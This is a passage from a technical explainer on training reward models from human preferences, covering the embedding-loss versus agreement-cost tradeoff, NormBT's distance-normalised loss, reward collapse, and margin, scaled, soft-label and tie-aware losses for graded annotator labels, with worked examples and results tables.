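If two answers have exactly the same features, no last layer can give them different scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) distinguishes the loss caused by merging answers in this way from the loss caused by using a single score.

They start with the excess loss, which is the model's average log loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows every pooled preference. Let $\bar p$ be the pooled preference for A over B. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs of answers with the same features as A and B. Then

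$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r_A - r_B))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p \log \frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

measures how far a predicted probability $q$ is from the true one, $p$, and is zero when they match. The split is exact because the model has to make the same prediction for every pair in a group with the same features. For a fixed prediction, the log loss is linear in $\bar p$, so the group's average preference $\tilde p$ is all that matters for choosing the scores. Whatever varies within the group is out of the model's reach, and the embedding loss measures that variation.

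Dong and colleagues illustrate the split with three answers, each described by two feature bits: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). The pooled preferences form the two-thirds cycle, which a model that gives each answer a single score cannot fit.

An encoder that keeps only the first bit gives A and C the same features, so the model must predict 50% for A against C, although only a third of people prefer A. The model can still give B a different score, but B ties on average with the merged answers, because two thirds of people prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B. Every $\tilde p$ is therefore one half, and equal scores match it exactly. The excess loss is 0.08 bits per comparison between different answers, all of it embedding loss.

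An encoder that keeps both bits distinguishes all three answers, so the embedding loss is zero. But the cycle still makes equal scores the best fit. The excess loss is again 0.08 bits, and this time all of it is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues argue that developers therefore face a tradeoff. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but expose more comparisons that no single score can reconcile, so features of intermediate richness may give the lowest total loss. Their example doesn't show this, since the extra bit left the total unchanged.

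### Can richer features make the best fit worse?

Suppose one encoder keeps everything that a coarser encoder does and adds more. A model can compute any score from the richer features that it could compute from the coarse ones, by ignoring the additions. The lowest attainable loss therefore can't be higher with the richer encoder. The agreement cost may rise, but by no more than the embedding loss falls.

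This argument holds if the score can be any function of the features. It also holds for a linear last layer if the richer encoder keeps the existing features and only adds new ones, because the new features can have a weight of zero.

The theorem behind the claimed tradeoff gives a lower bound on the excess loss:

$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2e_d + \frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\, \bar P_d$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $e_d$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$. $\bar P_d$ is a weighted share of the triples of answers that still form a cycle after the encoder has merged some answers, and $\ell_\delta$ depends on how lopsided the votes must be for a cycle to count. Adding features can only lower $e_d$, and Dong and colleagues prove that a lower bound on $\bar P_d$ rises as $e_d$ falls. But the loss need not rise with the bound, because the lowest attainable loss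 may lie far above it when the features are coarse.

The theorem also restricts the scores. For each pair, the gap may be no larger than the log-odds of $\tilde p$. Dong and colleagues call this a mild condition, and it is harmless when the scores can match every $\tilde p$. It can do damage when they can't. Suppose people split evenly between A and B, and between B and C, but 90% prefer A to C. These are the lowest excess losses with and without the restriction, averaged over the three pairs:

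| Encoder | Unrestricted scores | Restricted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Merges A and B | 0.10 bits | 0.10 bits |
| Separates all three | 0.07 bits | 0.18 bits |

The richer encoder does better when scores are unrestricted. Under the Bradley-Terry restriction, however, the even splits between A and B and between B and C force all three scores to be equal, so the model predicts 50% for A against C when the true figure is 90%. Merging A and B obscures the even split between B and C, which allows the model to score A above C. Because adding features tightens the restriction on some pairs, an intermediate encoder can perform best.

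### The experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers

Dong and colleagues also report intermediate optima in experiments on four datasets. One is synthetic, with several types of annotator whose combined preferences contain cycles. The other three come from real people and consist of joke ratings (Jester), which they turned into comparisons, rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). For the real data, they used two existing sentence encoders to turn each item into features. They varied the number of features and gave a single score to all items with the same features.

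In their plots, the embedding loss falls and the agreement cost rises as features are added. The total of the two is often lowest at an intermediate number of features on the artificial data and on Jester and Sushi. For MT-Bench, they say only that this may be the case. They give only curves, with no table of values, so it is hard to tell how much an encoder with an intermediate number of features lowers the total.

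Overfitting is a plausible cause, because a richer encoder has more scores to estimate from the same labels and can therefore predict new comparisons less well. But Dong and colleagues calculated the losses for the real datasets on the full data, including the preferences used for fitting, where a fully fitted richer encoder should do at least as well as a simpler one. For the artificial data, they estimated the losses from random samples, so sampling noise could shift the lowest point slightly.

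The more likely cause is incomplete fitting. Dong and colleagues found the scores by gradient descent with steps that shrank over time, and the procedure they describe doesn't impose the theorem's restriction. With more groups there are more scores to fit, and if the loss is an average over pairs, each score affects a smaller part of the loss and changes less at each step. If the procedure fits to group averages and weights all groups equally, it can also give small groups too much influence. Either effect could raise the measured loss even though better scores exist. Running the fit to convergence, with the same weights as in the reported loss, would show whether these effects explain the result.

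The results for DPO have a simpler explanation. Dong and colleagues averaged the implicit scores of a fixed policy within each group, without refitting them. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, but the policy's implicit gap is 4, which predicts 98%. If the encoder separates the two answers, the excess loss on this pair is 1.36 bits. If it merges them, the model predicts 50% and the excess loss falls to 0.03 bits. Merging helps because it removes a gap that was too large. Refitting the gap to 0.41 would eliminate the excess loss and still give the answers different scores.

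The encoder and the scores can also be trained together over several rounds, with high-scoring answers becoming more common in the data after each round, much as they do when a policy trains on the scores. Dong and colleagues prove that this process has no built-in tendency to reduce either the embedding error or the number of cycles. It can settle only when all the answers still in the data have equal scores, because any remaining difference would shift the data again. In ten rounds on artificial data, the total excess loss increased. The proof depends on the data changing between rounds, so it doesn't apply to the usual case of training an encoder on a fixed set of comparisons.

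The encoder in most reward models returns thousands of numbers, so it will rarely give two different texts identical features. The two programs that differ by one letter presumably have close but unequal features, so there is no embedding loss under the strict definition. Their scores can still be nearly equal if training doesn't enlarge the small difference between their features.

### Why similar answers produce small updates

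During training, each comparison changes the weights in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and let $g$ be their gap:

$$g = w^\top (h_c - h_r), \qquad L = -\log \sigma(g)$$

The loss changes with the gap at a rate of $-(1 - \sigma(g))$, and the gap changes with the weights at a rate of $h_c - h_r$. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the last layer, and its length is

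$$\lVert \nabla_w L \rVert = \underbrace{\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)}_{\text{prediction error}} \times \underbrace{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert}_{\text{distance}}$$

Two factors determine how much the model learns from a pair of answers. The first is prediction error, the probability the model gives to the rejected answer being preferred. It is near zero when the chosen answer's score leads by a wide margin and near one when it trails by a wide margin. The second factor makes the update smaller when the two answers have similar features, whatever the prediction error. Xie and colleagues argue that prediction error alone should determine the size of the update.

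The distance matters twice for the pair's own gap. It sets the size of the change in the weights, and the changed weights then multiply the same difference in features. With a learning rate $\eta$ and the features held fixed, one step of gradient descent raises the gap by

$$\Delta g = \eta \, \big(1 - \sigma(g)\big) \, \lVert h_c - h_r \rVert^2$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 0.4 points below the rejected one in each of two pairs, so the prediction error is 0.60 for both. The answers are nearly identical in the first pair, with features 0.5 apart, and very different in the second, with features 20 apart. The learning rate is 0.01.

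| | Near-identical pair | Dissimilar pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Distance between features | 0.5 | 20 |
| Length of the last layer's gradient | 0.30 | 12.0 |
| Change in the gap after one step | 0.0015 | 2.4 |

The dissimilar pair's gradient is 40 times as long as the near-identical pair's, and its score gap grows 1,600 times as much per step. One step is enough to correct the dissimilar pair, while the near-identical pair would need more than 250 steps at this rate.

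The formula is exact for the last layer, but most of a reward model's parameters are in the encoder, where Xie and colleagues have only an upper bound. They assume that if two answers have similar features, small changes to the encoder also affect those features in similar ways. Two texts could violate this assumption, so they measured the correlation between the distance between features and the length of the gradient of the gap over all parameters. It was 0.93 for Gemma 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 later.

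The effect also appeared in RewardBench, which sorts its pairs into four categories, Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew steadily with the distance between the two answers' features. Reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average and the closest features, while Chat and Safety pairs were much further apart. This fits the content of the pairs, since a refusal and a harmful answer share few words, while correct code and slightly wrong code share almost all of them.

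The ordinary gradient points in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. It is correctly small for two similar answers, because changing the weights does little to separate their scores. If the features were fixed and training ran long enough, many small updates would add up and the model would still reach the lowest loss. Xie and colleagues made only one pass through the data, as developers usually do, so pairs with small updates may still have scores that are too close when training ends.

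### Dividing the update by the distance

Xie and colleagues propose a correction called NormBT, which multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight:

$$L_{\text{NormBT}} = -\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r \rVert + \epsilon} \, \log \sigma(g)$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distance, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. After each batch of comparisons, 90% of the new average comes from the old one and 10% from the batch. Training treats the weight as a constant because otherwise the model could lower its loss just by pushing all the features further apart.

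In the example, if the average distance is 10, the near-identical pair has a weight of 20 and the dissimilar pair has a weight of 0.5. Both gradients in the last layer now have length 6.0. The score gap still grows by only 0.03 for the near-identical pair, compared with 1.2 for the dissimilar one, because growth is still proportional to the distance. NormBT reduces the ratio between these growth rates from 1,600 to 40.

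NormBT's correction resembles the rescaling of feature differences that Hollender and Kraiczy propose, but it changes only how much each comparison counts. If some set of scores matched every pooled preference, both the plain loss and the NormBT loss would be lowest at those scores. When no set does, NormBT puts more weight on fitting pairs with similar features than the plain loss does.

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with the plain loss and three variants. Two of them use the difference between annotators' ratings, either as a margin that the score gap should exceed or as a weight on the loss. The third, label smoothing, trains the model to predict a 90% preference for the chosen answer instead of 100%. These are the accuracies on RewardBench after training on 80,000 pairs from a mixed dataset called Unified-Feedback:

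| Loss | Gemma 2B, Reasoning | Gemma 2B, average | Llama 3.2 3B, Reasoning | Llama 3.2 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 75.4% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| Rating margin | 73.0% | 71.2% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| Rating weight | 78.1% | 72.5% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| Label smoothing | 72.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| NormBT | 80.7% | 73.6% | 76.9% | 77.0% |

(Xie and colleagues print an average of 75.2% for the plain loss with Llama, but the four categories average 74.7%.)

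The gains were concentrated in Reasoning, as the gradient formula predicts. On a second dataset, Skywork, NormBT raised accuracy on Reasoning from 77.5% to 80.7% with Gemma and from 67.1% to 74.6% with Llama. Accuracy fell slightly elsewhere. With Llama and Skywork, it fell from 86.0% to 83.8% on Chat and from 89.9% to 88.8% on Safety. Where the plain and NormBT models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct predictions were most common among pairs with a small distance.

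Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain the result. Across five random seeds with Gemma and 40,000 pairs, the average gain was 5.2 percentage points on Reasoning (standard error 2.1) and 1.5 points overall (standard error 0.6).

The evidence is more mixed on harder tests. NormBT raised the average on RewardBench 2 from 30.1% to 34.2%, but on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors, it raised accuracy only from 57.9% to 59.0%. Accuracy on RM-Bench's code questions was 50.2% with the plain loss and 50.1% with NormBT, no better than guessing. The correction was expected to help most on code, so stronger updates may not be enough when an encoder of this size can't distinguish working programs from broken ones.

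Xie and colleagues also used Gemma reward models to choose the best of up to about 400 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored the chosen answers with a larger reward model. Models trained with NormBT chose higher-scoring answers than models trained with any of the other losses. The researchers did not train a policy on the scores.

### Which parts of NormBT matter

The ablations, in which Xie and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, all used Gemma and Unified-Feedback:

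| Method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 75.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain, with gradient clipping | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Plain, with layer normalisation | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Plain, with a penalty on non-zero total scores | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| NormBT, without the running average | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| NormBT, with features averaged over all tokens | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| NormBT, with cosine similarity | 75.4% | 71.9% |
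| NormBT | 80.7% | 73.6% |

Layer normalisation puts the features of every answer on a similar scale but leaves some pairs much closer together than others, and it did not help with reasoning. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of very large updates, achieved about half of NormBT's gain on Reasoning. This suggests that a few oversized updates cause part of the problem.

Measuring the distance differently removed the benefit. The last layer uses only the last token's features, so the gradient contains the distance between those features. Averaging over all tokens, or comparing only the directions of the two feature vectors, gives a different quantity from the one in the gradient.

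Without the running average, NormBT did much worse than the plain loss. The distances between features drifted considerably during training, so dividing by the raw distance made the size of all updates drift too. A poorly chosen learning rate would have a similar effect, so this ablation doesn't isolate the balance between close and distant pairs. The speed at which the running average changed mattered less, with overall accuracy between 73.2% and 73.6% when the old average had a weight of 80%, 85% or 90%.

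Adding NormBT to the other losses raised accuracy on Reasoning from 72.3% to 81.0% for label smoothing and from 73.0% to 77.0% for the rating margin. The gain may be larger for label smoothing because it subtracts a fixed amount from the prediction error of every pair, which shrinks updates that are already small for similar answers and leaves NormBT more to correct.

All these models were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradient almost directly. Adam, a common alternative, rescales each parameter's updates using recent gradients. This would change the overall size of the updates, but it wouldn't correct the imbalance between close and distant pairs within a batch. The argument should therefore also hold for Adam, though the size of the benefit might differ.

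### When a close pair should count for little

Two answers can have similar features because the encoder failed to capture an important difference or because the answers are almost the same. The distance between their features isn't enough to tell which is the case. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce clusters of near-duplicates, and that comparisons within a cluster carry little information. An annotator who has to choose between two paraphrases may decide based on a trivial difference, such as a comma.

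NormBT gives these labels more weight. If the average distance is 10, an arbitrary choice between paraphrases whose features are 0.5 apart gets 20 times the weight of a label on a pair at the average distance. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the risk but say their datasets reduce it, because people curated or annotated most of the pairs and pairs with identical ratings were removed. The risk would be greater for a developer who samples both answers from the same policy and forces annotators to choose. Capping the weight or letting annotators mark ties might help, but Xie and colleagues test neither.

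Better accuracy on close pairs also doesn't show that their score gaps are the right size. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured gaps directly in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*. They trained small reward models on about 100,000 pairs with five objectives, including the plain loss and NormBT. For each objective, they compared the average gap of a model trained on the usual labels with that of a model trained on softer targets, such as an 80% preference instead of 100%.

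With NormBT, the average gap was 92% of its original size when Lin and colleagues kept each soft target with its own pair, and 86% when they shuffled the same targets among pairs. With the plain loss, the figures were 90% and 82%. Each objective has its own baseline, so these percentages can't be used to tell whether NormBT or the plain loss produces larger gaps. Accuracy revealed little of this shrinkage. It stayed within one percentage point of the baseline for every combination of objective and targets, even though gaps shrank by 22% with one of the other objectives.

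### Reward collapse

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (Song, Cai, Lee and Su, 2023) gives an older account of the problem. Reward models at the time often learned from rankings of several answers to each prompt. The paper reports that, late in training, the scores had the same distribution whatever the prompt, an effect it calls reward collapse. An open-ended request, such as one for a short story, should produce a continuous range of scores. A question with one right answer, such as the capital of New Zealand, should produce high scores for right answers and low scores for wrong ones.

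The cause lies in the training objective. For a ranking of $n$ answers from best to worst, training maximises

$$\sum_{i < j} U(r_i - r_j)$$

where $U$ is a utility function that rewards putting the better answer ahead. In the Bradley-Terry model it is $\log \sigma$. The prompt doesn't appear anywhere in this sum. If the network is flexible enough to fit every prompt separately, it solves the same problem each time and arrives at the same scores.

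Scores need a limit, because a consistent ranking would otherwise push the gaps between them up forever. Suppose scores have to lie between 0 and 5, and an annotator has ranked four answers. The Bradley-Terry objective is highest at scores of 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0. These scores are reasonable for four short stories of steadily declining quality. But they are a poor fit if the first two answers correctly name Wellington as New Zealand's capital and the last two name Auckland, because the gap between the two right answers is 1.6, almost as large as the gap of 1.8 between the second answer, which is right, and the third, which is wrong.

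The limit strongly affects the spread. If scores have to lie between 0 and 1, the same objective gives scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 for every prompt. That would suit the question about Wellington, but it would give the best and second-best stories the same score.

Song and colleagues proposed choosing the utility function based on the prompt. With $U(x) = x$ and scores between 0 and 5, the best scores for four answers are 5, 5, 0 and 0, which suits a factual question with two right answers. With $U(x) = -1/x$, ties carry an infinite penalty, and the best scores are 5, 3.4, 1.6 and 0. They proved that prompt-dependent functions can give different prompts different score distributions even when the network fits the rankings perfectly, and in their experiments these functions greatly reduced the collapse.

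Someone has to decide which prompts are open-ended to apply the remedy, because the rankings don't contain that information. Even that may not be enough. If only one of the four answers is right, $U(x) = x$ still gives a score of 5 to the top two, including a wrong one, because it splits the ranking in half regardless of how many answers are right.

Collecting many votes on each pair would remove much of the problem. If many people compared the two answers that name Wellington, they would split about evenly, while nearly everyone would prefer either one to an answer that names Auckland. The training objective would then differ from prompt to prompt, and so would the scores. Reward collapse depends on one consistent ranking per prompt and on training until the network fits it almost perfectly. Modern reward models more often learn from separate pairs in a single pass over the data, so both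 conditions are less likely to hold.

*InfAlign* (2024), a paper on training policies for the way developers will use them, provides later, indirect evidence. It uses a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 answers to each of ten prompts, then plots each answer's score against its rank. The curves differ from prompt to prompt, whereas under complete collapse all ten would coincide.

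This is evidence against complete collapse in that model, but the test was small and used prompts outside the training data, and the model learned from pairs instead of full rankings. More recently, *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) finds a related weakness, that score gaps can depend too heavily on the answers and too little on the prompt. Such a model may keep much the same gap between two answers under a different prompt, even one to which both are irrelevant.

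## How can graded labels be used in training?

Annotators often record how much better one answer is than another, but training often ignores this information. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators chose the better of two answers and then graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the choice, so training widens the gap between the two answers' scores in the same way whether the grade was "significantly better" or "slightly better".

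A tie has no winner, so the developer has to drop the pair or make annotators choose. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did both in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025). They asked three to five people to compare each pair on a scale with no option for a tie, averaged the three most similar votes, and left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar filter. Meta again collected four grades but trained only on pairs in the top two, which it treated alike. Such filters discard more data as policies improve. In the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs in the lowest grade rose sharply over the weekly batches, because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers.

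A grade records how much better the preferred response is, and it also gives some indication of how reliable the label is. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, and annotators also agreed with each other less often when the responses were similar.

### Three adjusted losses

Write $g$ for the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. The plain loss is $-\log \sigma(g)$, and developers have adjusted it in three ways:

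$$\text{margin:}\quad -\log \sigma(g - m)$$

$$\text{scaled:}\quad -m \log \sigma(g)$$

$$\text{soft label:}\quad -p \log \sigma(g) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-g)$$

The margin loss comes from *Llama 2*. In the version with larger margins, $m$ is 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the lower grades. A reward gap of 3 on a "significantly better" pair gives the same loss as a gap of 0 without the margin. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists UltraRM as another reward model trained with a margin.

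Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by $m$, where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3 for their grades "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Multiplying a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of the pair in the dataset.

A soft label gives a probability $p$ that the preferred response wins, instead of treating its win as certain. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trace this approach to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as possible values of $p$ for four grades.

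Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and the annotator labelled the chosen answer "significantly better". In the table, "push" is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap between the two scores widens. When the push is negative, training narrows the gap.

| Loss | Loss at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 1 | Push at a gap of 5 | Gap with the lowest loss |
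|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.01 | none |
| Margin of 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.12 | none |
| Scaled by 3 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.02 | none |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 2.94 |

Only the soft label sets a finite target for the reward gap in a single pair. Its loss is lowest when the gap is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, where the model predicts exactly $p$. The targets for the other three grades are 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The margin and scaled losses widen the gap faster than the plain loss, but all three keep widening it without limit.

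A soft label always widens the reward gap more slowly than a plain label would, even for the top grade, and it slows the lower grades more. At a gap of 1, a "slightly better" label with $p = 0.75$ gives a gradient with respect to the gap of only 0.02 in magnitude.

Wang and colleagues object to the margin loss because it assigns a loss of 2.13 to a pair that the model already ranks correctly, which they say could move the model away from correct predictions. This can't happen on the pair itself, because the update still widens the gap between the two scores in the right direction. Any harm would have to come from the update's effect on other pairs, which the same network scores.

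### What happens when graded labels conflict

The three losses differ more when people disagree. The values below are the best-fitting score gaps between A and B for two sets of votes. For "slightly better" and "significantly better" respectively, the margins are 1 and 3, the weights are 1 and 3, and the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95. A negative gap means that B scores higher.

| Loss | 75% say A is significantly better, 25% say B is | 60% say A is slightly better, 40% say B is significantly better |
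|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Margin | 3.70 | 0.40 |
| Scaled | 1.10 | −0.69 |
| Soft label | 0.97 | −0.12 |

In the first case, the margin more than triples the gap, to 3.70. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 3.70 means that 98% of people prefer A, when 75% do. Scaling does not change the gap, because the same weight multiplies both sides.

In the second case, the scaled and soft-label losses put B first, so a minority with strong preferences outweighs a majority with mild ones. The margin loss keeps A ahead by almost the same gap as the plain loss. Under the margin loss, the gradient of one label's loss with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however large the margin, whereas under the scaled loss a label with a weight of 3 can contribute a gradient of up to 3.

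In the earlier college-admissions chatbot example, 80% of users would rather not read about a grant and the other 20% have much to gain from it. If the majority answered "slightly better" and the minority "significantly better", and the developer gave these labels weights of 1 and 3, the two sides would total 0.8 and 0.6, so the majority would still win. The minority would need a weight of more than 4 to win. The grades show which side cares more, but the result depends on the weights the developer chooses.

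### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta tested two sets of margins on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
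| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain averaged half a point and was largest, at 1.6 points, on pairs with a clear difference. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches, so the standard error of each model's average accuracy is at least 0.4 points. The differences between the three models are somewhat more reliable than this implies, because all three were tested on the same pairs.

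The margin was meant to make the gaps between scores reflect the size of the difference between responses, but it also split the scores into a high cluster and a low one. The split was sharper with the larger margin. *Llama 2* warns that this could affect later training, because reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards.

Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling", but published no figures. The quoted phrase means that the margin helped less as the dataset grew, and doesn't suggest that it did harm.

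There are at least two plausible explanations. With more comparisons, similar pairs carry more conflicting labels, and the model can already learn from these which gaps should be small. The filter may also have made the margin less useful, because the large margins for the two remaining labels, "significantly better" and "better", are 3 and 2, which are much closer together than 3 and 0. Meta has not published a test of either explanation.

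Llama 3's annotators also sometimes edited the chosen answer to improve it. This provided another kind of graded information, a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last.

### Ratings against comparisons

A developer can also ask for a rating of each answer and train the model to predict it. Unlike comparisons, ratings have a zero point that stays the same across prompts. Wang and colleagues used a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful for any prompt. Their best Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, gave scores from about −33 to 3, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to have been chosen or rejected.

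Earlier comparisons of reward models trained on ratings with Bradley-Terry models used different data for each. Wang and colleagues had the same annotators rate both answers to a prompt from 0 to 4 and then compare them, which gave 7,118 usable comparisons. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and tested it on RewardBench. They also trained some Bradley-Terry models starting from the finished ratings model.

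| Training | From the original language model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (helpfulness only) | 93.0% | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The ratings model and the best Bradley-Terry model performed almost equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The margin loss result fits this conclusion poorly, because that loss also uses the grades but did no better than the plain loss when training started from the original model.

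The scaled loss's gain over the plain loss came from Chat-Hard (83.5% against 80.3%) and Safety (93.2% against 90.5%). It did worse on Reasoning (96.0% against 97.9%).

Differences of about a point also call for caution, because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench itself to choose among several saved versions of each model. Their 93.7% model scored 93.3% when they retrained it without 42 prompts that resembled benchmark prompts.

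The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with the graded preference. But when two answers had the same rating, the averaged votes still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, because a five-point scale is too coarse to register such differences.

Training the ratings model further on real comparisons, using the scaled loss, raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%. When *HelpSteer2-Preference* replaced those comparisons with pairs made from the difference between two ratings, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than before the extra training. Subtracting ratings creates graded labels but can't recover distinctions that the annotators never recorded.

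People often disagreed about the grades. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the raw comparisons was 0.49. Keeping the three most similar votes for each pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread or an average of zero raised it to 0.88. Much of that increase is automatic, because the method removes votes that disagree. Still, a model trained on all the votes for each pair did worse than one trained on the three most similar.

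Wang and colleagues also tested the three losses in DPO. On AlpacaEval, which compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the length-controlled win rates were 40.4% for the plain loss, 41.1% for the margin loss and 41.0% for the scaled loss, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. They call scaled DPO the best of the three, but these differences are too small to support a ranking.

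### Models with room for a tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties long before anyone trained a chatbot. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed in 1967 that an answer wins only if its lead clears a threshold $c$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(g - c), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-g - c)$$

Here $g$ is A's score minus B's, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 gives ties a share of their own:

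$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{g/2} + e^{-g/2} + \nu}$$

In both models, ties are most common between equal answers and become rarer as the gap grows, but the models imply different things about what a developer loses by ignoring ties. Suppose equal answers tie half the time, which makes $c = 1.10$ and $\nu = 2$, and the true gap between A and B is 2. The last two columns show the gap an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would give with unlimited votes.

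| Model of ties | A wins | Tie | B wins | Fitted gap, ties dropped | Fitted gap, each tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If people follow Davidson's model, dropping ties wastes data but leaves the gap correct, because the odds of a win against a loss are still $e^g$. If they follow Rao and Kupper's, dropping ties makes the gap 40% too large. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer makes the gap too small in both cases. None of these errors reverses the order of A and B, so a test of accuracy would not detect them.

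The margin loss, $-\log \sigma(g - m)$, is exactly the Rao-Kupper loss for a win, so it assumes that an answer wins only if its lead exceeds a threshold of $m$. With a threshold of 3, two equally good answers would tie 91% of the time.

### Grades as estimates of the vote

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, treat a grade as an estimate of the pooled preference. Each label becomes a number $Z$ between 0 and 1. "Better" is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75. The loss is the soft-label loss with $Z$ in place of $p$. Their one assumption is marginal unbiasedness:

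$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

A single annotator can be far from the truth, but the labels for a pair must average out to the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer. With binary labels this is the usual assumption. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, then 80% of the labels are 1. With finer scales, the same average can arise from labels that vary less:

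| Values allowed | One way to average 0.8 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% "better", 20% "worse" | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% "better", 40% tie | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% "better", 80% "slightly better" | 0.01 |

The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so its average depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, the three scales would therefore produce the same scores, and finer grades help only by reducing noise in a finite dataset. Liu and colleagues prove that moving from binary labels to any finer scale that meets the assumption never increases Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise and appears in bounds on the error for new data. The theorem does not quantify the improvement, and there would be none if annotators used only the two ends of a five-point scale.

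A "tied" option removes noise in the same way. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* explains in its summary for non-specialists that someone who finds two answers equal but can only choose "better" or "worse" must give a wrong label.

The assumption gives "slightly better" an unusual meaning. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a small typo. Nearly everyone would choose the clean one but call it only slightly better. The model of Liu and colleagues requires a label close to 1 here, because the pooled preference is close to 100%. If annotators choose "slightly better" and the developer records 0.75, the fitted gap is 1.10, while a 99 to 1 vote would give 4.60. The smaller gap may better describe how much the typo matters, but it no longer estimates how people would vote.

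Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Annotators would then have to predict other people's choices. The experiments did not test how well they can do this, because they used no annotators. Instead, a 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a probability for each of about 80,000 pairs, and Liu and colleagues drew binary, three-level and five-level labels that matched those probabilities on average.

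Reward models with 1 and 2 billion parameters were more accurate on held-out pairs and on RewardBench when trained on the finer labels. Including some tied pairs also helped, even when the total number of pairs stayed the same. These results support the argument about noise, but the experiments were set up so that its assumption held, so they can't show how well that assumption describes human grades.

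### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

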